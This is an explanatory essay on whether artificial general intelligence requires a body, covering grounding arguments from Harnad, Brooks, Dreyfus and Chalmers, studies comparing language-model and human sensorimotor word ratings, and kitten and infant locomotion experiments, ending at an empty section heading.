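# Embodiment and general intelligence: whether a mind needs a body, and how general capability can be measured in advance

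## What do general intelligence, embodiment and advance measurement mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of tasks, whereas a chess program matches them in only one. Embodiment is the possession of a physical body through which a system senses and acts. Whether AGI requires embodiment is an old dispute, mostly between two schools. Functionalists hold that intelligence is information processing and that the hardware makes no difference. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, trace that view to the "physical symbol system hypothesis" that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in 1976. The rival school is called embodied cognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, its members agree on little except that viewing the mind as a computer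 leaves out the body's part in thinking. Ziemke (2003), in *What’s that Thing Called Embodiment?*, found that many researchers by then considered a body necessary for any intelligence, natural or artificial, but agreed on very little about what kind of body it had to be. Language models, which learn mainly from text and do a great deal without a body, have since revived the dispute.

A related problem is how to establish what a system can do before its developers train or release it. The dispute affects this problem because nobody can measure general intelligence in advance without deciding whether it includes tasks such as mending a tap.

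### Four claims that sound like one

People who say that AGI needs a body may mean any of four things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. An example helps to distinguish them. A householder tells a system that receives and produces only text that the kitchen tap drips from the spout even when it is shut. The system replies with a sound plan: close the valve under the sink, plug the drain so that no screw falls in, prise off the cap, undo the handle, pull out the cartridge, take it to a shop to match it, fit the new one, and open the valve slowly. The system can't carry out any of these steps because it has no hands.

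The *understanding claim* is that nothing can understand anything without a body. On this view, the plan is a useful arrangement of words, and the system understands neither taps nor water. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, whom Ziemke quotes, wrote in 1999 that intelligence "requires a physical instantiation, a body". They cannot have meant hardware alone, because then every server would count as having a body. Ma and Narayanan reject the idea that computers are already embodied. They argue that a machine's physical form plays no part in the computation, since an engineer can swap one machine for another and get the same result. The strongest version of the claim is that the body is literally part of the thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this thesis "Constitution", and its critics reply that bodies merely cause thinking, as food and sleep might.

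The *acquisition claim* is that general intelligence can develop only through a body, whether or not the system keeps that body afterwards. If engineers train a robot for years in real kitchens and then copy its network to a server with no camera or arm, someone who holds the acquisition claim can still call the copy generally intelligent, while someone who holds the constitution claim has to say that it has lost part of what made the robot a thinker. People often hold both claims. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), for example, proposes that true understanding is possible only for agents that live in the world and learn about it by interacting with it.

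The hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is closer to pure acquisition: embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for *creating* generally intelligent agents. Its main support is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent, human or animal, has a body, and that evolution connects the simpler cases to the more advanced ones. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but not much more. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) points out that the field has only one example to work from, human intelligence, and so has to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have.

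The claim that intelligence needs a body also has a milder, practical version. Ma and Narayanan deny that a body is necessary in principle, but they expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodied systems because a sufficiently rich and consistent digital environment is so hard to build. They also concede that a body may be the only tractable route to physical intuition, the feel for how objects fall, slip and jam, though they add that a system can be intelligent without that intuition.

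The *scope claim* concerns the word "general". It holds that a system that cannot mend a tap, as a plumber can, does not match people across the full range of what they do, even if it understands taps perfectly well and acquired that understanding legitimately. No experiment can settle this, because the dispute is about what "general" ought to cover, and definitions of AGI differ on that point. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes the 2023 framework Levels of AGI, in which physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, includes a definition of "physical AGI" as the capacity to reuse knowledge across diverse tasks, environments and bodies, and to acquire new competence efficiently when existing knowledge is not enough. Generality in this sense is different from doing one job better. A robot that replaces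 the same cartridge in the same tap ten thousand times without error has high performance but hardly any generality. The term "physical AGI" is arguably evidence against the scope claim, because the word "physical" would be redundant if general intelligence were physical by definition.

The last claim, the *evidence claim*, is that only physical performance would be convincing proof. Harnad (1991) gave the classic statement of it in *Other bodies, Other minds*. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge, exchanging typed messages with it, could not tell it from a person. Harnad's Total Turing Test requires the candidate to show all of our linguistic and robotic capacities, and to do everything real people can do in a way that a person cannot tell apart from how real people do it. Part of his reason was the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols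 come to be about anything. The ability to pick out the objects that words refer to is one answer to this problem, and a machine confined to text lacks that ability. He did not think that passing even this harder test could guarantee a mind. The evidence claim matters more now than it did in 1991, because language models can pass the typed version, as Ma and Narayanan note, and many people who accept that result still do not accept that it proves intelligence.

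None of these commits a person to the others. A functionalist may say that the text-only system understands the repair but refuse to call it general until it can hold a wrench. A follower of Pfeifer and Scheier may say that AGI covers only cognitive tasks, but that this system will never have it because it understands nothing. A third person may think that a system without a body could in principle understand taps, but that no amount of text from this one will show that it does, since the internet is full of instructions for mending them.

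Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that works online and may ask a cooperative human to act for it, provided the human only follows instructions and all the ideas come from the agent. If the householder in the kitchen example follows the agent's plan step by step and the drip stops, the repair is better evidence than the plan alone, because a bad plan would probably have left the tap dripping. But the householder may also have felt a thread catch and eased the screw back without thinking, using knowledge that wasn't in the agent's instructions. This makes it hard to enforce the rule that the human contributes no ideas.

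### What counts as a body

Ziemke distinguished six notions of embodiment, so calling a system embodied tells us little unless we know which notion is meant. The loosest requires only that a system be "structurally coupled" to its environment. Quick and colleagues, whose 1999 definition he discusses, made this precise by saying that a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can disturb the state of X and some of X's possible states can disturb the state of E. A granite outcrop in the Antarctic qualifies, since the wind wears at the rock and the rock deflects the wind. Requiring a physical body would still include the outcrop, as well as chairs. Ziemke's other notions add a history of interaction with the environment, a bodily form like an organism's, a social setting, or life. His example of bodily form is a small wheeled robot whose builders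 set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing it needed to respond to particular sounds. If embodiment requires life, no robot of the present kind is embodied, and giving a language model arms would not make it embodied either.

For artificial systems, four arrangements matter most.

The simplest example of a *physical body* is a robot with cameras, joints and motors in a room. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) also counts wearable devices, such as glasses with a camera and a built-in assistant, as embodied from the user's point of view. The user does the moving, so this case is closer to the householder at the sink than to a robot.

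A *simulated body* exists only in software. A program computes limbs, gravity and collisions, and the system receives simulated sensations and sends back movements. Ma and Narayanan describe this kind of virtual embodiment as a middle position in the dispute, one that Yann LeCun and others have defended. Fung and colleagues use "virtual" more broadly, including both Meta Motivo, a model that controls a humanoid figure under simulated physics, and animated faces for customer service or therapy. An animated face may win a user's trust, but it has no simulated physical world to act on, so it hardly bears on whether intelligence needs a body.

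*Control of a computer* means reading a screen or a file, then clicking, typing or running code. The agent acts and sees the results without having a body. Fung and colleagues do not count an agent as embodied if it operates only on the web and has no visual form. Stan Franklin, whom Ziemke quotes, did count autonomous software as embodied, in the sense of being coupled to its surroundings. Paolo and colleagues extend the word to an intelligent network router that learns from the traffic passing through it. The same program can thus be embodied or disembodied depending on the author, and readers may mistake this difference in vocabulary for a disagreement about minds. It is least confusing to use "embodiment" for physical bodies, "virtual embodiment" for simulated ones, and neither term for computer control.

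The fourth arrangement is *learning from records of other people's bodies*. A text-only system has never touched a tap, but many of the people who wrote its training text had. Video captures more of this physical experience, and recordings that include the actions themselves capture more still. In ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, a Finnish trade-press report, Vincent Mitchell of the company General Intuition describes one such source, a platform to which video-game players upload billions of clips a year. With the laboratory Kyutai, the company used 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League to train a model that simulates a four-player match at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' key presses. These are the company's own figures, and the recorded bodies are virtual cars. Mitchell favours games and simulation partly because of cost, since nobody can teach a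 car to avoid collisions by repeatedly driving it into a wall. He grants that physical systems must eventually learn to work under real-world conditions.

A system learning from records, unlike one in the other arrangements, does not choose the action. It can find out what happened when someone else overtightened the screw, but it cannot try a quarter-turn less and see the result. How a system learned is also separate from what it acts through now. A network that learned from text and video may later control a robot arm, and one that learned in a robot may later run on a server.

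### Models, policies, benchmarks and harnesses

In this field, a *model* is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust through training to improve its outputs. A *language model* learns mainly to predict text. Training on an enormous body of writing adjusts the model to give high probability to the word or word-fragment that comes next. Paolo and colleagues call this main stage essentially static because the data are fixed beforehand and the model does not gather them. A second stage shapes the model's answers, for instance by rewarding those that people prefer. Current language models usually also learn from images and from trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

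A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines an agent as having sensors that register something about the environment, a policy that maps that observation to an action, and actuators that carry out the action. A *robot policy* is the program, usually a trained network, that turns a robot's observations into movements. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction as input. Given the instruction "undo the screw on the handle", it produces the movement that turns the screw anticlockwise, whereas a language model can produce a sentence describing that movement.

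*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person at a distance. Fung and colleagues exclude teleoperated robots from their definition of an AI agent because they lack autonomy, but teleoperation is still a useful comparison when a policy fails. If a skilled person working through the same arm and gripper can't get the cartridge out either, the hardware may be at fault, and the failure is weak evidence about the policy. Demonstration videos that don't disclose teleoperation are misleading because the competence they show is the operator's.

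A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring, so that results from different systems are comparable. A benchmark for household repair might consist of fifty faulty kitchen taps, with twenty minutes to fix each and a pass if nothing drips an hour later. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In this example, it depends on whether a high score would show skill at household repair or only at fixing those fifty taps.

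The *harness* is the software around a model during a test: its instructions, its memory, the tools it may use and the interface through which it acts. Adding a parts catalogue and a file for notes may raise a model's score even though the model itself has not changed. A benchmark result therefore depends on both the model and the harness. In robotics, it depends on the policy, the harness and the particular machine.

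### Before training, before deployment, in use

Developers can try to find out what a system can do at three stages. Before training, they have only a plan (the amount of data, the amount of computation and the size of the model) and the results of smaller or earlier systems. Any estimate of capability based on these is an *advance prediction*. After training, the developers or outside examiners can test the system on the fifty taps. This *pre-deployment evaluation* can be careful and repeatable, but it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Once the system is in use, people can observe it under the conditions that matter, such as a corroded tap from 1974 with a toddler reaching into the toolbox, but by then a failure can flood a kitchen or hurt someone's hand.

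The gap between laboratory testing and real use is wide for machines that move. An opinion piece, Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, lists ordinary events that can make a whole machine fail even when every component has passed its own test: the light changes, something covers a sensor, the network drops out, or a child steps the wrong way. A software update can also alter behaviour that operators thought they understood, and somebody then has to evaluate the machine again.

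The decision to release a system depends on a judgement about what will happen after deployment. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots make beds, hand over hot coffee and bring residents water for their pills. They think this will stay fiction unless robots are safe. Their piece opens with a resident asking for a bath, "nice and toasty". To run it safely, a robot needs the cognitive ability to know what temperature scalds old skin, and the physical ability to run the water to a safe temperature and notice if it is wrong. Whoever approves the robot needs evidence of both abilities. Approving a text-only system requires a different mix of evidence, because the system can't scald anyone by itself, but a willing person may carry out a plan it produces.

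## Does understanding the world require a body?

In 1990 Stevan Harnad, who proposed the Total Turing Test, asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He called this the symbol grounding problem and explained it with the example of a woman who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. When she looks up the word for "horse", she finds only more characters, and looking those up leads to others, so she never learns what the word refers to. A code-breaker might manage it, but only because she already speaks a language whose words she can apply to things. Nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language, and Harnad thought that a computer which only manipulates symbols was in the same position. His remedy was to connect a basic stock of words to things through the senses, and then use those words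 to define others. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to do without symbols. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that researchers were wrong to program machines to reason first and leave perception and movement for later. His own robots had layers of simple control, each running from sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central model of the room because it could always look again. Ma and Narayanan take Brooks to mean that intelligence strictly needs only perception and action, and that internal models just make it more tractable. A robot like Brooks's has no grounding problem, since it has no symbols to ground, but it is also far from being able to hold a conversation.

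From the 1970s on, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of what people know is bodily know-how that nobody can write down in full. A plumber tightening a tap cartridge knows when to stop. She can say "until it's snug", but that helps only someone who already knows what snug feels like. Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, summarizes Dreyfus as claiming that separating intelligence from the body makes about as much sense as separating cognition from memory.

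In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the two people. It handles small talk well, but when the remaining islander says that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes their verdict that a system trained only on form "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

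Put together, these ideas make an argument with three premises:

1. A word means something to a system only if something other than words links it to the world.
2. Text alone cannot supply that link.
3. Only sensing and acting through a body can supply it.

It follows that a system which has never had a body does not understand the world. Few of these writers would accept the whole argument. Brooks had little interest in words, and Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with something else, such as pictures.

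### Do words need a link to something other than words?

The philosopher Chalmers argues against a broad version of this premise, the thesis that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He counts awareness of one's own body as sensing, and says his argument applies equally to the claim that thought requires movement. The thesis dates back at least to Aristotle, who held that the soul never thinks without an image. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. But both were talking about human beings, and Chalmers notes that they made an exception for angels.

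Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in that description seems contradictory. Chalmers argues that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise, and he considers possible reasons. One is the theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. Another is that all thinking partly consists of bodily processes. In each case he finds decent evidence that *some* thought is like this but little evidence that *all* of it is. For example, the concept "red" plausibly contains something visual, but it is much harder to identify anything visual in the concept "two".

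The argument rests on an intuition, and Chalmers calls it "far from conclusive". There are no human examples of pure thinkers, and he thinks it very likely that a person with no working senses from birth would never develop the ability to think. Someone who already believes that thinking is a bodily activity can reply that the pure thinker only does something that looks like thinking from outside. Chalmers answers that if this activity meets every other condition for thinking, it would be on a par with thinking whatever we called it. This probably won't persuade a committed opponent, but it seems to be up to the opponent to say what is missing from the proof about primes.

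Even if Chalmers is right, his pure thinker would understand little about the world. He concedes that it could not fully have concepts such as "red", "painful" and "loud", or "walking" and "dancing", and that it could not know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space mathematically but not in the ordinary way. It could speculate that something causes its thoughts, but it could not think about water, because nothing would connect it to water. The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all words, but it is still plausible for the words that matter in a kitchen.

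### Can text supply the link?

Chalmers next gives the pure thinker the ability to read and write. It can now read that Obama is from Hawaii and was president of the United States from 2009. After it reads enough such sentences, Chalmers argues, it can think about Obama, much as a newspaper reader who has never met him can. Obama caused people to write about him, and their writing caused the system to use his name. Similarly, if two identical systems ran, one on Earth and one on a planet where people gave the name "water" to a different chemical, each would use "water" to talk about its own planet's liquid, because the people it learned the word from had drunk that liquid.

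Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reach a similar conclusion about actual language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The title refers to the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that these models use to represent words, whereas Harnad was writing about symbols. According to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, which means being about something in the world, as central. They hold that some models trained only on text achieve it through their causal history. Much of their case concerns the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, though they think some models can achieve referential grounding in limited domains without that stage.

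But Harnad's Chinese dictionary also has the right causal history, because the people who compiled it had seen horses. If a causal chain is enough for reference, then the woman refers to horses whenever she copies out the character for "horse", even though she has no idea what she is referring to. So reference must require much less than understanding does. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* similarly questions what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière do not say that it is, and they leave open whether language models understand anything.

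A better reply to Harnad is that a huge body of text contains far more than a dictionary does. People who write about colours reveal, without meaning to, that orange is closer to red than to blue. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a model trained on text about colours or directions arranges them internally in nearly the same pattern as a model that has also learned from images. Text therefore contains information about how colours relate to each other, even if it doesn't convey how they look. In 2004 Goertzel doubted that a machine could get common sense from general reading, because understanding the text would itself take common sense. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem and proposed writing the basic facts out in simple English. Language models instead got round this by training on a huge amount of text. The text behind GPT-3, a model from 2020, would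 take a person 20,000 years to read, according to an estimate mentioned in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

The octopus now seems a poor analogy for a language model, because it had eavesdropped on two people, whereas a language model has learned from a vast number of accounts of bears, sticks and what to do with them. Current models also learn from images and from tasks with checkable answers, so an argument about systems trained only on form no longer applies to them directly. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who were making a point about meaning as well as a prediction about performance. *Language writ large*, a published dialogue with ChatGPT about these questions, accepts that the models perform well but denies that they understand. It says they have no sensorimotor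 grounding, and attributes some of their apparent depth to constraints inherent in human language at scale. It is hard to think of a typed conversation that would decide between that explanation and Chalmers's.

Text seems to be enough for a system's words to refer to things in the world, and for the system to learn a great deal about how those things are related. It leaves out whatever people know but can't put into words, such as a plumber's sense of how tight a "snug" fitting should be.

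### Does the link have to be a body?

If words need a link to the world and text supplies only part of it, the rest might come from something other than a body, such as a camera fixed to a wall, which sees without moving. Not all researchers who study how concepts get their meaning from perception and action insist on a body either. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, the theory of grounded cognition allows concepts to draw on a person's situation and on regularities of the environment, such as the constant downward pull of gravity.

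In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that a mind does need a body. They say planning in the abstract does not work, because whether a route is feasible depends on how tall the traveller is and how much weight the floor can take. They also say a sentence is somebody's interpretation of a scene. For example, "a room with toys on the floor" already suggests a mess. "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out cooking, allergies and religious rules, and nobody could list all the exceptions. In their best example, a person asked why a banana of a certain shade is safe to eat must eventually fall back on the fact that other people have eaten similar bananas without harm.

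This is a good argument that someone needs a body to discover such facts, but others can then learn them secondhand. People learn most of what they know about dangerous things, such as that hemlock is poisonous, from the experience of others, usually in words, and it's unclear why a machine could not do the same. The point about planning is stronger, since a robot can't work out from general advice about floors how a particular floor will respond to its weight. Even so, it shows only that the system needs facts about a body, which an engineer could supply as measurements. Tan and Jaiswal also define embodiment to include sensing and acting in a virtual environment, so their conclusion, if true, would not require a physical body.

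Paolo and colleagues also rely on the idea of "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an object lets a creature do. A chair affords sitting, but only to something with the right sort of body. They think that AGI requires a grasp of affordances and that only an embodied agent can acquire one. A text-only system can list what chairs afford to people, but it has no affordances of its own in a kitchen. An agent on the internet does have affordances there, since it can click links and fill in forms. If general intelligence requires the capacity for affordances, a digital agent could meet that requirement.

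Paolo and colleagues also argue that language models state falsehoods fluently because nothing is at stake for the models and they cannot care about the truth. They want agents that value their own continued existence and their ties to people, and that learn the value of truth by depending on it. They may be right about what language models lack. But their example of existing systems that come closer to embodiment is the recommendation systems of social media, which have a goal tied to the survival of the product and learn almost entirely from their users' reactions. These systems have something at stake and, like the network router that Paolo and colleagues also count as embodied, they keep learning from feedback. Neither property requires a body in the ordinary sense, and a recommendation system has no more of one than a chatbot does.

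Dreyfus's point about know-how is the hardest to answer. Goertzel gives an example from Cyc, a database in which programmers spent years writing out common sense in formal logic. Cyc had 14 definitions of the word "in", and in Goertzel's view none of them quite captured the meaning, which people learn by putting one thing inside another thousands of times. He thought that a logical definition was possible in principle but very laborious without that experience, and concluded that a body was enormously useful for teaching a machine but not strictly necessary. Chalmers accepts that a system without a body would lack practical understanding of bodily skills. The remaining disagreement is over how much other understanding depends on practical understanding. Most of us would say that someone who can explain exactly why a tap drips, but can't mend it, at least partly understands taps. People born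 with restricted movement or senses offer a more direct test than such intuitions do.

### How much depends on the definition

Ma and Narayanan try to settle the matter by asking what intelligence consists of. They collect five established definitions, among them "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and extract four properties which, they claim, would together satisfy all five. They then argue that each is available without a body:

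- *Motivation* is a preference for some states of the world over others. A system that only manipulates symbols has no reason to rank one above another, so the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols. It does not have to come from hunger or pain.
- *Prediction* needs no grounding at all, since language models predict text superbly from statistics.
- *Causal understanding* comes from acting and seeing what changes, and the thing that changes can be a file.
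- *Learning from experience* requires a way to tell better states from worse ones and a method for reaching the better ones. Programs have learned to play chess and Go above human level in exactly this way.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. Some writers reply that motivation must originate in a living organism's struggle to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently difficult goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also provide motivation.

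Even if the argument shows that each of the four properties can exist without a body, it doesn't show that all four can exist together, at human breadth, without one. A chess program arguably has all four, but only for chess. For the general case, Ma and Narayanan rely on their imagined online agent, which sets out to earn money. They say it could handle arbitrarily complex tasks "if implemented optimally", but this assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute.

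The bigger problem is the choice of properties, which can come close to deciding by itself whether understanding requires a body. Ma and Narayanan set aside emotion and consciousness as features of human intelligence in particular. They also describe intelligence as mastery over one's own environment, so an agent that works only with web pages needs no feel for the physical world. The chess program does well by this description, because its environment is a board. But if "a wide range of environments" has to include physical ones such as kitchens, the internet agent fails the definition they quote. *NeuroAI and Beyond* goes to the other extreme and suggests a broad description of intelligence as adaptive behaviour that allows an organism to "learn, survive and reproduce". An octopus easily meets that description, while a language model is excluded without being tested.

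The meaning of "embodiment" also varies. Ma and Narayanan use it to mean presence in the physical world, while *NeuroAI and Beyond* includes simulated systems that sense and act within the physics of their world. If a program became generally intelligent by living in a simulated house, Ma and Narayanan could cite it as proof that intelligence needs no body, while *NeuroAI and Beyond* would count it as embodied. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other interpretations of their terms could lead to other conclusions. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodied systems, but this is a judgement about engineering, and it depends more on the richness of the surroundings than on having limbs.

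### Every agreed example has a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond* argues from the agreed examples of intelligence, all of which have bodies. This argument avoids most of the problems above because it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. Paolo and colleagues also appeal to these examples. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue similarly from human achievement. They list embodiment among the ingredients of symphonies and scientific theories, and attribute the present limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and, apparently, of awareness.

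Every known intelligent animal has a body, but this is weaker evidence that a mind needs one than the number of examples suggests. Crows, chimpanzees and octopuses are not independent cases, because they all descend from common ancestors that already had bodies. They are also all made of cells, eat food and eventually die, so the same reasoning would make digestion necessary for intelligence too. Until the twentieth century, every competent chess player digested food, but computers now play chess well without doing so.

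Another problem is that the list includes only agreed cases, which excludes language models, the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body. People disagree about them partly because they have no bodies, so we can't learn much about the dispute from a list that leaves them out. *NeuroAI and Beyond* allows that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and proposes that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind, but without a test that distinguishes the two, this only restates the hypothesis.

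The induction does support the more modest conclusion that, without other information, it would be sensible to try to build general intelligence through embodied learning, the only route we know for certain has led to it. But we now have other information, because language models have made substantial progress without bodies, and researchers can look for specific weaknesses that result from not having one.

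### Where the missing body shows

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains the reasoning behind looking for measurable differences between the concepts of a system that learned only from text and those of a system with grounding. Researchers can study any difference they find, but if they can find none, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters.

Xu and colleagues compared models with people directly, using about 4,442 English words from two large surveys. In one survey, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they were. In the other, 3,500 people rated how far they experienced each concept through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google. A typical question was how much one experiences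 "flower" by smelling, or through actions of the torso. The researchers ran each model four times and checked how closely its ranking of the words matched the human one.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, a 2023 preprint, compared how people and two OpenAI models rate words on a range of dimensions. The ratings matched strongly on most dimensions that do not involve the senses or movement, and significantly less well on those that do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, GPT-3.5's median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.64 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. GPT-4's was 0.77 and 0.57.

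People also disagree with one another, so the researchers in the published study tested whether a model matched an individual person less well than another person would. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model was a worse match.

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
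| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decline from top to bottom is what someone who thinks understanding requires a body would predict. A second analysis, which complicates this a little, compared how models and people arrange words by similarity, so that "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the OpenAI models, the sensory arrangement was only slightly less humanlike than the non-sensory one, but the movement arrangement was far less humanlike. For the Google models, the sensory and movement arrangements were both far less humanlike than the non-sensory one, with no significant difference between the two.

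GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and their ratings were closer to people's on dimensions related to vision. In the preprint, GPT-4's ratings of how easy a word is to picture had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings, compared with 0.26 for GPT-3.5. For visual experience, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.27. The researchers admit that they can't isolate the effect of the images, since OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differed. If the images explain the gain, that counts against the need for a body, because GPT-4 learned from them without ever moving.

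In these tests, the model estimates how much people would say a word involves their senses and parts of their body. A perfect score would show that the model knew a lot about human experience, but a robot with an excellent sense of touch might still do badly. A low score may mean only that people seldom write about these associations. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports a later study, by Wu and colleagues, in which further training on a sample of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. More data can therefore reduce at least part of the deficit without a body, though the model may simply have learned how people use the rating scale.

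The models in the 2025 study are old now. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used different words and dimensions, so it is not an exact replication. In the most similar part, models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as taste, touch, self-motion and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, while those of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89. Larger models did better. The gap between models and people on direct questions therefore looks fairly small and may still be closing.

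The researchers found a much larger gap between models and people when they stopped asking directly. In another experiment, they gave each model abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each, as people had been asked in an earlier study. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, feelings and internal states, social content, and word association, then compared the mix for each of 293 words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. In a similar experiment with other words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models' answers were more like one another's than like people's, and larger models did not reliably do better.

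This gives embodiment some support, but the details fit the theory imperfectly. Overall, the models mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, though often for different words. They clearly left out emotions and internal states, and gave word associations instead. If feelings are perceptions of one's own body, as some psychologists think, we should expect this gap in a system without a body. The gap could also arise because developers train chatbots to prefer a tidy definition over a memory of being afraid. Chlapanis and colleagues found features inside Google's Gemma family of models that track sensorimotor and social content. When they artificially strengthened these features, the models produced more of the corresponding properties. The models therefore contained this information but did not ordinarily use it as people do.

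## What do people and animals with restricted movement or senses show?

If general intelligence can develop only through a body, people with less bodily experience than usual should think less well, at least about the things they missed. It would be unethical to test this by depriving a child of the use of its limbs or eyes, so researchers have compared what people born blind, without arms or unable to walk know with what other people know.

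Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, uses neuroscience to argue that general intelligence requires a body. Understanding a sentence about an action engages some of the same brain areas as performing it, and some researchers think that abstract concepts grow out of concepts of the body and its movement through space. Kremelberg takes this as strong evidence that people need a body to develop language and other advanced abilities. He says the evidence "likely applies to all agents", including machines. He argues that adding sensors to a robot would not be enough, and advises engineers to plan the body along with the mind from the start and to make it as much like a human body as possible.

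Both parts of this argument have problems. A brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Kremelberg also gives almost no separate argument for extending the conclusion from people to all agents. At one point he says only that embodied experience may be "an efficient approach" to giving a machine's symbols meaning, which is much easier to defend.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that thought grows out of movement. He called roughly the first two years of life the sensorimotor stage. In his account, a baby first knows a rattle as something to grasp and shake, and only gradually learns that it still exists when it is under a blanket. By the end of the stage, the child can try out an action in its head before doing it, and he thought later reasoning builds on this ability. If Piaget was right, and movement is the only way through this stage, a baby who could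 hardly move would have trouble with nearly everything that comes afterwards.

### Kittens and crawling babies

The best-known evidence that movement matters is an experiment that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and had each pair spend time together in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its walking carried the other round in a basket. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walker could make the scene change by moving. When the experimenters later lowered the kittens towards a surface, the walkers stretched out their paws to meet it and the riders did not. On a ledge between a shallow step and an apparent steep drop, the walkers chose the shallow side, while the riders went to either side.

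Two animals can therefore receive nearly identical images and learn different things from them. A system that learns only from video resembles the rider, since nothing it does changes what it sees. But Held and Hein tested whether a kitten could use sight to guide its own body, which unsurprisingly takes practice, and did not test anything like general intelligence. The riders also had bodies and could move about in the dark between sessions. They lacked only the experience of seeing the world change as they walked, and after two days of moving freely in a lit room, they passed the tests too.

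Something similar may happen when human babies begin to crawl. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews studies that found a correlation between babies' ability to get around by themselves and their spatial skills, along with newer evidence of a link to spatial language. A plausible reason is that a baby who crawls round a sofa after a ball has to keep track of the ball as her position changes, while a baby in someone's arms can leave that to the adult. But babies who crawl early may be maturing faster in general, so children who never crawl are a better test.

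### Children who cannot walk or speak

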